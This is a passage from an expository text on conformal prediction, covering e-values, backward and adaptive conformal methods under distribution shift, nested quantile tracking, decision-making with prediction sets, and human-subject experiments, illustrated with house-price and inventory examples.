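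The method assumes independent examples, and it is unclear whether it extends to exchangeable ones. Its guarantee also covers only a level chosen from the past data and then used for every new object, so it does not cover the agent who picks 95% for villas and 80% for terraced houses. With plenty of calibration data, the band has almost no width and both intervals already have the right overall coverage, but the average penalty is still 1.57.

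A simpler way to choose one level for all objects is to hold out a third set of past examples, look at the widths of the prediction sets for those examples, and fix the level before calibrating or predicting anything new. This leaves fewer examples for fitting and calibration.

### E-values

The second remedy covers every way of choosing, including the agent's. It replaces the p-value of a candidate label with an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose mean is at most 1 when the candidate is the true label. Gauthier and colleagues use

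E(y) = (score of y) / (average of all n + 1 scores, including that of y),

where the scores have to be positive. Dividing the n + 1 scores by their average gives n + 1 numbers that add up to n + 1. If the examples are exchangeable, these numbers all have the same mean, which must be 1.

The prediction set at level ε contains every label with an e-value below 1/ε. If the set at the chosen level misses the true label, the penalty is 1/ε, and the true label's e-value is at least that large. If the set contains the true label, the penalty is 0. The penalty therefore never exceeds the true label's e-value, and since that e-value averages at most 1, so does the penalty. This property, called post-hoc validity, holds however the user chooses ε, even if they know the true label.

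For ordinary conformal sets, the corresponding limit on the penalty is one divided by the p-value. This limit has a mean of 3.6 for the 19 houses. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* proves that a nested family is post-hoc valid if and only if its sets come from a valid e-value in this way. For example, the fixed interval of ±30 comes from a score that is 1 for labels outside the interval and 0 for labels inside.

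Another e-value is 1/(3.6p), where p is the p-value. It gives the ordinary intervals, but with every error level multiplied by 3.6. The 95% interval for the house, [240, 360], becomes an 82% interval that anyone may pick after seeing the whole family of intervals.

According to *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, the precursors of conformal prediction in the late 1990s relied on e-values, which did not yet have that name. P-values took over because they led more naturally to prediction sets.

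### What e-values cost in width

For absolute residuals, the e-value interval has a half-width equal to the sum of the calibration residuals divided by (n + 1)ε − 1. The 19 residuals add up to 312, which gives these half-widths for the house:

| Confidence level | Ordinary conformal | E-value from absolute residuals | E-value from p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 35 | 40 |
| 80% | 28 | 104 | 60 |
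| 90% | 40 | 312 | infinite |
| 95% | 60 | infinite | infinite |

A 90% interval of ±312 thousand around a predicted price of 300 thousand is too wide to be useful. It is this wide because an e-value can have a mean of at most 1. An ordinary 95% set defines an e-value that equals 20 outside the set and 0 inside, and it uses all of that mean at one level. A family of sets that is safe at every level has to divide the same mean among the levels.

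A better score narrows the sets much more than extra calibration data does. Unlike p-values, e-values change if the forecaster squares the residuals. With normal errors, a standard deviation of 20 thousand and unlimited calibration data, the 90% half-width is 160 thousand for absolute residuals, 63 thousand for squared residuals (the figure from Chebyshev's inequality) and 47 thousand for fourth powers, compared with 33 thousand for an ordinary interval. The forecaster has to choose the power before seeing the calibration data, and *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* notes that there is little guidance on which score to use. It proposes that users state how much they value excluding a label at each level, and then derives the e-value with the highest expected value on that scale.

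The guarantee also averages over the chosen levels, so a reader given a 90% set cannot assume that sets with that label miss at most 10% of the time. Suppose a forecaster uses 90% sets for half the houses and 50% sets for the other half. If the 50% sets never miss, the 90% sets can miss 20% of the time without violating the guarantee, because the average penalty is then 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.

### Fixing the size and reporting the level

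Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, use e-values to reverse the usual order. The user sets a limit on the size of the set, and the method reports a level. They work with classification, where size is the number of labels:

1. Choose a rule for the largest permitted number of labels. It may depend on the calibration data and the new object.
2. Compute the e-value of every possible label for the new object.
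3. Find the smallest ε at which the set is within the limit, and report that set and that ε.
4. Treat each calibration example in turn as if it were new, find its level in the same way, and average these levels.

The last step estimates the average error level, and the user can take one minus this average as the approximate coverage. The approximation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of two averages, which is reasonable if the level varies little but can fail badly otherwise. In the example of 90% and 50% sets, the guarantee also allows the 50% sets to miss every time, as long as the 90% sets never miss. Half of all sets would then miss, although the average error level is 30%. Gauthier and colleagues also derive a bound that avoids the approximation, but it is looser and depends on how much the scores vary.

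The approximation held in experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier that was right 91.1% of the time. Each experiment limited the sets to one, two or three labels and ran 200 times with 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration images. Coverage was always higher than one minus the average level.

Gauthier and colleagues also tried the backward method on 569 breast tumours, each benign or malignant. Ordinary 98% sets for 200 test cases contained one diagnosis 166 times, both 33 times and neither once. The backward method never gives both. Instead, it expresses the doubt about hard cases through the reported error level, so a doctor who ignores that level may be worse off than one who sees both diagnoses. When ordinary conformal prediction was run at the backward method's average error level, 196 of the 200 sets contained one diagnosis and four contained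 both, so most of the improvement came from accepting a higher error level.

If the size limit is the same for every object and the examples are independent, e-values are unnecessary. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, the user can count how often the model's top few labels include the right one on the calibration set. The same approach works for the fixed-width interval for the house. Counting residuals gives the ±30 interval a confidence level of 80%, while the e-value from absolute residuals gives it only 43%. The backward method is more useful when the limit changes with the object, for instance when a doctor will consider more diagnoses for unusual patients.

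### Learning which level to use

In their work on adaptive coverage policies, Gauthier and colleagues train a small neural network to choose the level for each object. They train it to minimise the average size of the sets plus λ times the average error level, where a larger λ puts more weight on coverage. For training, they treat each example in the calibration set in turn as the new object. Reusing the calibration data like this would normally be a problem, but e-values allow the level to depend on those data.

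They tested the network on CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration images, and compared it with two methods that use the network's average level for every image. These are the mean numbers of labels per set, over five calibration sets:

| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, level chosen for each image | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| E-values, one level for all images | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
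| Ordinary conformal, one level for all images | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

At λ = 50, choosing the confidence level for each image made the e-value sets 15% smaller. They were still 38% larger than ordinary conformal sets at the same average level.

In regression with absolute residuals, the width does not depend on the object, so the network has no differences in width to adapt to. On simulated data with a noise standard deviation of 1, the intervals at λ = 50 were 9.3 wide on average. By the width formula, this corresponds to an error level of roughly 18%, at which an ordinary interval would be about 2.7 wide. Gauthier and colleagues call such sets too large for practical use and recommend scores that adapt to the object, or other e-values. They also concede that someone with a record of earlier rounds of calibration and prediction can use it to choose a good level in advance, and that ordinary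 conformal prediction may then be the better choice.

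## Validity when the data change over time

All the guarantees so far assume that the examples are exchangeable, and some also assume that they are independent. Prices, epidemics and share markets change over time, so forecasters often cannot assume exchangeability.

### A series that drifts

Suppose an estate agent keeps using an old pricing model while the market moves away from it. The model's absolute errors on ten successive sales, in thousands, are

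5, 8, 6, 9, 11, 10, 14, 13, 17, 19.

The agent calibrates on the first four sales and gives an 80% interval for the fifth. From then on, she adds each sale to the calibration set before predicting the next.

| Sale | Half-width of the 80% interval | Model's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 11 | miss |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | hit |
| 7 | 11 | 14 | miss |
| 8 | 14 | 13 | hit |
| 9 | 14 | 17 | miss |
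| 10 | 14 | 19 | miss |

Four of the six intervals miss. If the sales were exchangeable, the probability of four or more misses would be below 2%.

The proof by ranks requires the newest error to be equally likely to have any rank. Here errors tend to grow over time, so the newest tends to be one of the largest. If the errors grew with every sale, the newest would always be the largest, and every finite interval would miss. Collecting more old sales would not help, since their small errors keep the intervals narrow.

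Methods with stronger assumptions can also fail when the distribution shifts. In a simulation in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), the running error rate of 95% conformal intervals stayed around 5% until the shift, then rose to about 8%. Intervals from a linear model with normal errors did about as badly, even though this was the right kind of model for the data.

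### A promise about the long run

If we assume no relationship between past and future sales, the next house could sell for any price, and no method can limit the probability that a finite interval misses that price. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore drops the guarantee for each step and requires only coverage on average over time.

This long-run validity is the asymptotic validity defined earlier, except that it must hold for every sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses the labels. It concerns the number of misses in a single sequence, without averaging over hypothetical repetitions.

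### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, achieve long-run validity with a simple correction. The forecaster keeps a working level εₙ, which may differ from the target ε, and gives the prediction set at that level. After seeing the label, the forecaster changes the level to

εₙ₊₁ = εₙ + γ(ε − errₙ),

where γ is a positive step size and errₙ is 1 if the n-th set missed its label and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the working level by γ(1 − ε), which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by γε. The working level can leave the range from 0 to 1, so the method gives the set of all labels at level 0 or below and the empty set at level 1 or above.

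Take the 19 calibration houses from the earlier example, a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05. Each miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. These are the first five sales after the market has changed:

| Sale | Working level | Half-width | Model's error | Result | Next working level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 40 | 45 | miss | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 60 | 35 | hit | 0.060 |
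| 3 | 0.060 | 60 | 50 | hit | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 60 | 70 | miss | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | infinite | 55 | hit | 0.025 |

The adaptive interval misses two of the five prices, whereas the ordinary 90% interval, ±40, would have missed four. But 19 houses are too few to give a finite interval when the working level is below 0.05, so the agent has to answer "any price" for six sales in a row, until the level is back at 0.05.

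Gibbs and Candès prove that after N predictions, whatever the data, the share of misses differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (γN).

The proof has two steps:

1. The working level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes it by less than γ. If it falls below 0, the next set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level rises. If it goes above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so the level falls.
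2. Adding up the updates gives ε_{N+1} = ε₁ + γ(εN − number of misses). The excess of misses over εN is therefore exactly (ε₁ − ε_{N+1})/γ. By step 1, this is at most (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ)/γ in either direction, and dividing by N gives the bound.

In the table, the excess is (0.100 − 0.025)/0.05 = 1.5, which is the two actual misses minus the expected 0.5.

With these settings, the number of misses always stays within 19 of a tenth of the number of predictions. For the first 21 sales, any number of misses would satisfy this bound, and it takes 1,900 sales to guarantee an error rate within one percentage point of the target. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, 0.005, it takes 18,100. A larger step tightens the bound and makes the sets react faster to change, but it also makes them swing more between too small and too large.

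Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, giving 90% intervals for the squared daily return. They refitted a standard volatility model every day on the last 1,250 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for some shares, and the intervals failed for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over 500-day windows differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce, and the method did well on all 12 shares they examined. These results depended on the choice of score, which divided each error by the predicted value. Without that division, even the adaptive method's coverage varied widely.

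They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting Joe Biden's vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone from east to west. Coverage dropped sharply with a fixed level when the count reached a new time zone, but stayed near 90% with the adaptive method.

### Random sets have the same guarantee

Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström point out that the proof works for any predictor whose set contains every label at level 0 or below and no labels at level 1 or above. The sets need not be conformal, and at the levels in between they can even be completely random.

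An extreme case is a predictor that gives the empty set at every level above 0. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, it misses three times, which takes the working level from 0.1 to −0.035. It then gives "any price" until the level is above 0 again, gives one more empty set, and from then on repeats a cycle of nine "any price" sets and one empty set. Its long-run error rate is exactly 10%, although none of its sets contain any information about a house's price. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a similar example that uses the widest possible interval most of the time and the narrowest for the rest.

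An error rate close to the target is therefore no evidence that an adaptive method's sets are good. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström asked whether conformal sets are at least more informative than others when the data are not exchangeable. In the wine experiment described earlier, conformal and textbook least-squares intervals did almost equally well. Their error rates were 9.94% and 9.91%, although the step size of about 0.014 guarantees only a rate within about one percentage point of the 10% target. The textbook intervals take less computing and had a slightly better interval score (3.235 against 3.244), but they were infinite more often (0.22% of the time against 0.08%). On handwritten digits the conformal sets were a little better, with 0.039 wrong labels per set compared with 0.051.

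In another test, they trained on the 4,898 white wines and predicted the 1,599 red ones without refitting. A quantile forest, which combines many decision trees to predict quantiles, used all the white wines for training. It had a better interval score than conformal versions that set some aside for calibration, except when these set aside 99%. This makes sense, because calibration leaves less data for training and no longer provides a guarantee when the new wines are of a different kind. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström say that the question should be tested on more data sets.

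### Why the sets can cross

A forecaster who wants a whole family of sets can run a separate update for each confidence level, but the sets may then stop being nested. This is easiest to see in a common variant of the method that adds η(err − ε) directly to the half-width after each outcome, where η is the step size.

With η = 10 thousand, the 80% half-width grows by 8 after a miss and shrinks by 2 after a hit, while the 90% half-width grows by 9 or shrinks by 1. Suppose the half-widths start at 28 and 40, and the model's next two errors are 35 and 37. Both errors are outside the 80% interval and inside the 90% interval. The half-widths become 36 and 39 after the first sale, and 44 and 38 after the second. The 80% interval is now wider than the 90% interval because each half-width is updated using only its own interval's hits and misses.

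Crossing is common in practice. When *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* applied separate updates to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, the predicted quantiles crossed at 87% of time steps on average. Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, note that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention do not accept epidemic forecasts whose intervals cross.

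### Updating all levels together

Ochoa Rivera and Tewari propose two methods that keep the thresholds in order:

- **Projected gradient** updates every threshold separately, then replaces the whole list with the closest one in the right order. If two neighbouring half-widths have crossed, both become their average. The next update starts from the repaired list.
- **Exponentiated gradient** updates the gaps between neighbouring thresholds. It multiplies each gap by a positive factor, rescales the gaps so that they still add up to the largest possible score, and keeps each above a small minimum. The thresholds cannot cross because every gap is positive. Widening one gap raises all the thresholds above it, so the levels share information.

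They compared these methods with separate updates on 50,000 simulated scores, whose distribution kept its width but drifted up and down at random. Exponentiated gradient stayed closest to the nine true thresholds. Projected gradient did about as well as separate updates, so ordering the thresholds did not by itself make them more accurate.

Ochoa Rivera and Tewari also predicted yearly US inflation from monthly data for 1950 to 2025, at 99 confidence levels. All the methods ended with error rates close to their targets. Separate updates reached the targets fastest, which they attribute to overcorrection, where intervals that are too wide make up for earlier ones that were too narrow. Their own methods were slower but gave smoother intervals that were always nested.

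Keeping the sets nested can cost the guarantee for arbitrary data. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* proves that projected gradient can miss its target error rates forever. For example, let the 80% and 90% half-widths both start at 40, with η = 10 as before, and let the model's errors repeat this pattern:

5, 5, 37, 5, 5, 37, 5, 5, 5, 37.

The first two hits shrink the half-widths to 36 for the 80% interval and 38 for the 90% interval, so the error of 37 is a miss at 80% and a hit at 90%. The update then gives 44 and 37, which would make the 80% interval wider than the 90% interval, so both half-widths are set to their average, 40.5. This undoes part of the 80% interval's correction for its miss. After ten sales both half-widths are back at 40 and the pattern repeats. The 80% intervals miss 30% of the time, and the 90% intervals never miss.

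That paper's remedy, the multi-level quantile tracker, keeps a hidden list of thresholds that may cross and publishes an ordered version of it. It corrects the hidden list using the misses of the published one, so no correction is lost. On the series above, its 80% intervals miss exactly 20% of the time and its 90% intervals exactly 10%. The long-run guarantee holds at every level whenever the model's errors are bounded.

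Ochoa Rivera and Tewari's theorems instead limit the average squared distance between the thresholds and the true quantiles, provided that the scores are random and every possible score has at least some minimum density. A fixed pattern like the one above does not meet this condition. Their own simulated scores do not meet it either, because at any moment they fill only a tenth of the possible range. The good results in their simulations are therefore evidence separate from the theorems.

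### What each guarantee promises for the next prediction

If the examples are exchangeable, a 90% conformal set misses the next label with probability at most 10%, and in the online setting the errors are also independent. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström call this much stronger than the adaptive guarantee, which gives no probability for the next label. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a correct long-run error frequency does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time.

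On the total number of misses, however, the adaptive guarantee can be the stricter one. These are the figures for a 10% target:

| Predictions | Misses if errors are independent (about 95% of the time) | Misses guaranteed by the adaptive method, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 to 16 | 0 to 29 |
| 10,000 | 941 to 1,059 | 981 to 1,019 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,412 to 100,588 | 99,981 to 100,019 |

If each of a forecaster's sets had exactly a 10% chance of missing, the forecaster's miss rate after 10,000 predictions would fall outside the adaptive range about half the time. To stay inside that range, the adaptive method has to make some sets too large and others too small, depending on its record so far.

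Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the size of these swings under extra assumptions. In the simplest case, where the distribution never changes and the initial calibration is perfect, the mean squared difference between the next set's true error probability and ε is at most γ/2. This allows a typical difference of up to 5 percentage points for γ = 0.005 and about 16 for γ = 0.05.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this instability is unavoidable. They require the share of misses in N predictions to stay within κ/N^β of ε on every sequence, where a larger β is stricter. The number of misses can then differ from εN by at most κN^(1−β). When errors are independent, the typical difference is √(ε(1 − ε)N), or 30 misses in 10,000 predictions at ε = 10%. With κ = 0.5, chance alone would rarely exceed the limit for β = 0.3, which is about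 315 misses, but would very often exceed the limit of about 8 for β = 0.7.

For ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, the distances between each set's coverage, given the past, and the stated level add up to a total that grows like √N. They prove that a method that meets the long-run requirement can match this rate if β is at most ½, but if β is larger, which makes the requirement stricter, the total must grow at least like N^β.

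Their method uses ordinary conformal sets as long as the number of misses would stay within the limits whether the next set hits or misses. If another miss would break the upper limit, it gives the set of all labels. If another hit would break the lower limit, it gives the empty set, which always misses. In simulations of 250,000 predictions, these forced sets added almost nothing to the total for β = 0.3, but their contribution grew roughly like N^0.7 for β = 0.7. Adaptive conformal inference, with step sizes that shrink over time to meet a limit of the same kind, did worse for all three values of β that they compared.

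A forecaster who is unsure whether the data are exchangeable can therefore add a loose long-run limit on the error rate with little downside. With κ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the error rate after 10,000 predictions is certain to be between about 7% and 13%, whatever the data.

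## Acting on prediction sets

Guarantees about prediction sets concern how often the sets contain the label, but someone ordering stock or bidding for a house must choose a single number. *Choice under uncertainty*, an online chapter on forecasting, lists point forecasts, prediction intervals and predictive distributions in increasing order of sophistication. The type a person needs depends on what they want from the decision.

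### One order from a point, a set and a family

The retailer from the earlier example buys units at 20 cents and sells them at $1. A model predicts demand of 300 units. Suppose the model's 19 past errors are the signed errors used earlier to build a predictive distribution. Adding them to 300 then gives demands from 240 to 340.

At these prices, the best order on average is the 80% quantile of demand. Gneiting's argument implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the prices has no reason to report that quantile. With only the point prediction, the obvious order is 300.

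A single 90% interval, [260, 340], does not determine the best order either, because the 80% quantile could be anywhere inside it. A cautious retailer can still choose the order that maximizes the worst-case profit over the interval. The worst demand is 260, so the retailer orders 260 and earns 260 × $0.80 = $208.

The whole family of prediction sets is enough to find the quantile. The 60% interval is [284, 316], and if demand is equally likely to fall above or below it, demand exceeds 316 with probability 20%. One-sided sets make that assumption unnecessary. The 16th smallest of the 19 past demands is 316, so by the rank argument the next demand is at most 316 with probability 16/20.

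| Basis for the order | Order | Average profit on the 19 past demands | Profit reached with probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point prediction | 300 | $230.80 | $207.00 |
| 90% interval, best worst case | 260 | $206.90 | $208.00 |
| One-sided 90% set, best worst case | 267 | $212.20 | $213.60 |
| Whole family, best expected profit | 316 | $232.60 | $203.80 |

The one-sided set in the third row contains every demand of at least 267, the second smallest past demand. The next demand is lower than the second smallest past demand with probability 2/20.

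So a nested family can replace the point prediction here. Its narrowest intervals shrink toward 300, and the other sets give the quantiles. If the wholesale price rises to 70 cents, the retailer can move to the 30% quantile, 290, without a new forecast. But this increases average profit by only less than $2 compared with ordering 300.

### A theorem for cautious agents

The retailer who wants the highest profit that she can count on with probability 90% is maximizing what financial analysts call value at risk. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study this kind of agent in general. For each object x, the agent chooses an action a(x) and a promised utility ν(x) such that

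P(u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where u(a, y) is the utility of action a when the label is y. The agent wants the average promise to be as high as possible. Kiyani and colleagues prove that such an agent loses nothing by receiving a well-designed prediction set instead of the full distribution and then taking the action with the best worst case inside the set.

The proof is short. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a version for a single object with a known distribution:

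1. Let a* be the best action and ν* the utility it promises. Form the set of all labels for which a* yields at least ν*.
2. The promise holds with probability at least 1 − ε, so this set contains the true label with at least that probability.
3. Inside the set, a* never yields less than ν*. The action with the best worst case therefore promises at least ν*.
4. No valid set can promise more. Its best worst-case utility is itself a promise that holds whenever the set contains the label, and ν* is the highest promise possible.

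For the retailer, a* is an order of 267 and ν* is $213.60, so the set is every demand from 267 upwards. The ordinary interval [260, 340] guarantees only $208, because it uses part of its permitted error to exclude demand above 340, even though such demand does her no harm.

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because constructing the ideal set in step 1 requires solving the retailer's problem first. The set is then a way of passing on the solution. The theorem does not imply that a set built without her problem in mind will serve her equally well.

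Kiyani and colleagues also justify the worst-case rule for sets that someone else designed. If the agent knows only the sets and their average coverage, and ε is below 0.5, no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage.

Risk-Averse Calibration is a practical method that starts from a model's estimated probabilities. For each object, it computes the highest utility it can guarantee at every level of coverage, then calibrates one number that fixes the trade-off between utility and coverage. If the examples are exchangeable, the sets are valid however bad the model is, and a bad model only lowers the guaranteed utility.

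### When the premises fail

The designer of the set has to know the agent's utility. Suppose the retailer also loses 50 cents in goodwill for every customer she turns away. The set of all demands from 267 upwards is now useless to her, because demand could be arbitrarily high and her possible loss is unlimited whatever she orders. With the ordinary interval [260, 340], she can order 287 and still count on about $202.60. A set tailored to one utility can therefore be much worse than a general-purpose one for an agent whose utility is slightly different. Kiyani and colleagues leave the effect of a misspecified utility to future work.

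The promise is also only marginal, so it can fail far more often for some objects than for others. In the earlier example of two shops, demand is always 50 units at one and evenly spread between 0 and 100 at the other, and units cost 20 cents. With 90% coverage at each shop, the retailer can promise $40 at the first and $8 at the second. But the retailer can cover the first shop every time without lowering its promise, which allows 80% coverage at the second while keeping 90% on average. The second shop's promise then rises to $16 and the average promise rises from $24 to $28, but the second shop's promise now fails one time in five. Its manager has the same complaint as the villa owner in the dispute over average guarantees. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to groups fixed in advance. If the data drift and the sets lose their coverage altogether, the probability that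 the promise holds is no longer known.

Finally, the agent has to be averse to risk in this particular way. A retailer who sells every week and cares about total profit would give up about $20 an order by choosing 267 instead of 316. Value at risk also doesn't measure how bad the remaining cases are. The order of 267 has the same value at risk whether demand in the worst 10% of weeks is 260 or zero, even though she loses $53.40 at zero.

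An agent who maximizes expected utility needs calibrated probabilities instead. A forecaster is calibrated if, among cases given the same predicted distribution, the labels follow that distribution. Acting as if the forecast were correct then gives the highest expected utility of any rule based on the forecasts alone. Like validity, calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. Simeone points out that a forecaster who ignores the object and always predicts the overall distribution of the labels is perfectly calibrated.

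Kiyani and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays, a classification task with four possible diagnoses. Maximizing expected utility with a calibrated model gave the highest average utility, but led to no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration at ε = 0.02 reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. That is a good trade-off by most standards, but it depends on a table of utilities that the researchers drew up with the help of AI.

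### Best sets that are not nested

The sets that are best for a cautious agent need not be nested as ε varies, as Kiyani and colleagues observe. Suppose a farmer must choose a crop before knowing the year's rainfall, with these utilities:

| Crop | Dry year (7%) | Normal year (80%) | Wet year (13%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorghum | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Maize | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Pasture | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At 85% confidence, the best choice is sorghum, which yields 10 with probability 87%, and the best set is "dry or normal". At 90%, sorghum is too risky. The best choice is then maize, which yields 8 with probability 93%, and the best set is "normal or wet". A dry year is in the 85% set but not in the 90% set.

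Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström argued that prediction sets should be nested because a set excludes a label only when the evidence against it is strong enough. But the farmer's 90% set leaves out dry years because she is prepared to lose her maize in one, which has little to do with evidence. Her 85% and 90% sets are both right for her. They become a problem when a water company reads them as forecasts, because drought is then possible at 85% confidence but not at 90%.

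In this example, a nested family that adds the most probable years first consists of "normal" up to 80% confidence, "normal or wet" up to 93%, and all three kinds of year above that. If the farmer uses only the family's 85% set, maize has the best worst case, with a promise of 8, which is 2 less than she could get if the sets didn't have to be nested. At 90% and 95%, she loses nothing by using the nested sets.

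She can avoid that loss if she has the whole family of nested sets. Wet years enter at the 80% level and dry years at 93%, so wet years must have probability 13%, dry years 7% and all other years 80%. From these she can work out that sorghum succeeds with probability 87%. The water company can use the same family for its own decision. This favours nested sets for any forecast with many users, and tailored sets for a single user with a known utility. However, the calculation requires the levels to be right for this particular year, and marginal validity ensures only that they are right on average.

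Expected-utility maximizers with different utilities can share one suitably calibrated forecast. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether something similar is possible for risk-averse agents.

### What people do with sets

Real people may follow neither rule. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a 2025 review by Hullman, Gelman and three colleagues, finds that the value of conformal sets for human decisions is still hard to establish, because it is unclear how coverage relates to people's goals and strategies. A risk-neutral person has no single best way to use a set, so the review describes several strategies people might follow.

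The most careful trial in favour of conformal sets tested only classification. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues randomly assigned 450 paid participants to one of three tasks: recognizing objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. Within each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three.

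People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given the top three labels on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the emotion task, for example, their accuracy was 59.1%, compared with 55.4%. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label. When Cresswell and colleagues increased the average set size on the emotion task from 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell to 56.9%. They found no consistent effect on speed.

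The trial did not include a group that saw only the model's single best guess, so it can't show that a set is better than a point prediction. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the model's best guess was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, and people would have done better by copying it. The model was also more accurate than the assisted participants at classifying names, but not at recognizing objects.

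*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did compare conformal sets with the single guess, in a large online experiment that was again on classification. For easy images, participants were no more accurate with conformal sets than with the single guess, and sometimes less accurate. The sets had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were small. But exchangeability fails for those images, so the coverage guarantee does not apply.

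The evidence in regression is mixed and concerns prediction intervals in general rather than conformal ones. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Those who saw an interval were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than those who saw a single temperature. Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017), in *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, found that the advantage extends beyond students and does not depend on education.

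In a production planning experiment, by contrast, prediction intervals did not improve decisions. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, gave each participant a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval and asked them to set production levels for the following week. Making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, or the other way round. People who saw intervals adjusted less to the unequal costs than people who saw point forecasts.

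Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule of thumb that would be nearly optimal with 85% intervals. One rule that could work at that level is to choose the order with the best worst case within the interval. If shortages cost twice as much as leftovers, the best order is the 67% quantile of demand, and the rule gives the point two-thirds of the way up the interval. When demand is normally distributed, that point is the 68% quantile with an 85% interval, but the 59% quantile with a 50% interval and the 74% quantile with a 95% one. People given a single interval therefore need one at a suitable level, as well as a rule for using it.

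More information about a prediction can also persuade people to follow it when it should make them hesitate. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020) asked 95 people, mostly students and researchers, to estimate the rents of seven flats before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw one of four kinds of distribution around it. The final estimates of people who saw a distribution were at least as close to the prediction as those of people who did not, even when the distribution was very wide or had two peaks with the prediction in the low-probability gap between them.

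This result is weak because the differences between the groups had a p-value of 0.07. McGrath and colleagues also paid bonuses for estimates close to the "true" rent, which they defined as the model's own prediction, so the experiment cannot show whether agreeing with the model made anyone more accurate. They cite an earlier experiment in which people decided when to salt roads before snow. Adding error bars to the forecast increased profits, but adding explicit probabilities did not increase them further.

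### Giving a point and a set together

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two. The case for giving both comes from van der Laan and Alaa, in *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*. When labels are very noisy, intervals may be too wide to guide an action directly. A point prediction can then determine the action, while the interval shows how far wrong it might be. They require two properties:

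- **Calibrated points:** among all cases with the same point prediction, the average label equals that prediction.
- **Valid intervals for each prediction:** among the same cases, the interval misses with probability at most ε.

Suppose a model predicts a price of 300 thousand for each house in a large group, but the houses sell for between 240 and 320 thousand, with prices spread evenly. A dealer who relies on the prediction and buys one for 290 thousand would expect to gain 10 thousand but would lose 10 thousand on average, because the mean price is 280 thousand. The error also widens the interval. A symmetric 90% interval has to extend 52 thousand on each side if it is centred on 300 thousand, but only 36 thousand if it is centred on 280 thousand.

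The method of van der Laan and Alaa corrects the points and builds the intervals from the same calibration data:

1. Add the new object to the calibration set with a candidate label.
2. Use isotonic regression to replace the model's predictions with the non-decreasing function of them that best fits the labels. This function is a series of flat steps, and each step is the average label of the cases on it.
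3. Compute the absolute residuals from these corrected predictions, and find their 1 − ε quantile among the cases on the same step as the new object.
4. Keep the candidate if its own residual is no larger than that quantile, and repeat for other candidates.

A test of the method used data on 15,656 people in a US survey of medical spending to predict the logarithm of each person's use of health services, with a target coverage of 90%. One deliberately miscalibrated model overestimated by 0.69 for non-white people and 0.51 for white people. Correcting the point predictions reduced both errors to about 0.01 or less. Ordinary symmetric intervals were 3.40 wide and covered 93.3% of non-white people and 86.5% of white people. The new intervals had an average width of 2.20 for non-white people and 2.91 for white people, and covered 90.2% and 91.1% of them, respectively. Conformalized quantile regression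 gave narrower intervals for white people, at 2.68, but covered only 88.1% of them. The gain was smaller with a well-calibrated model, where ordinary intervals were 2.82 wide and the new ones were 2.14 wide for non-white people and 2.86 for white people.

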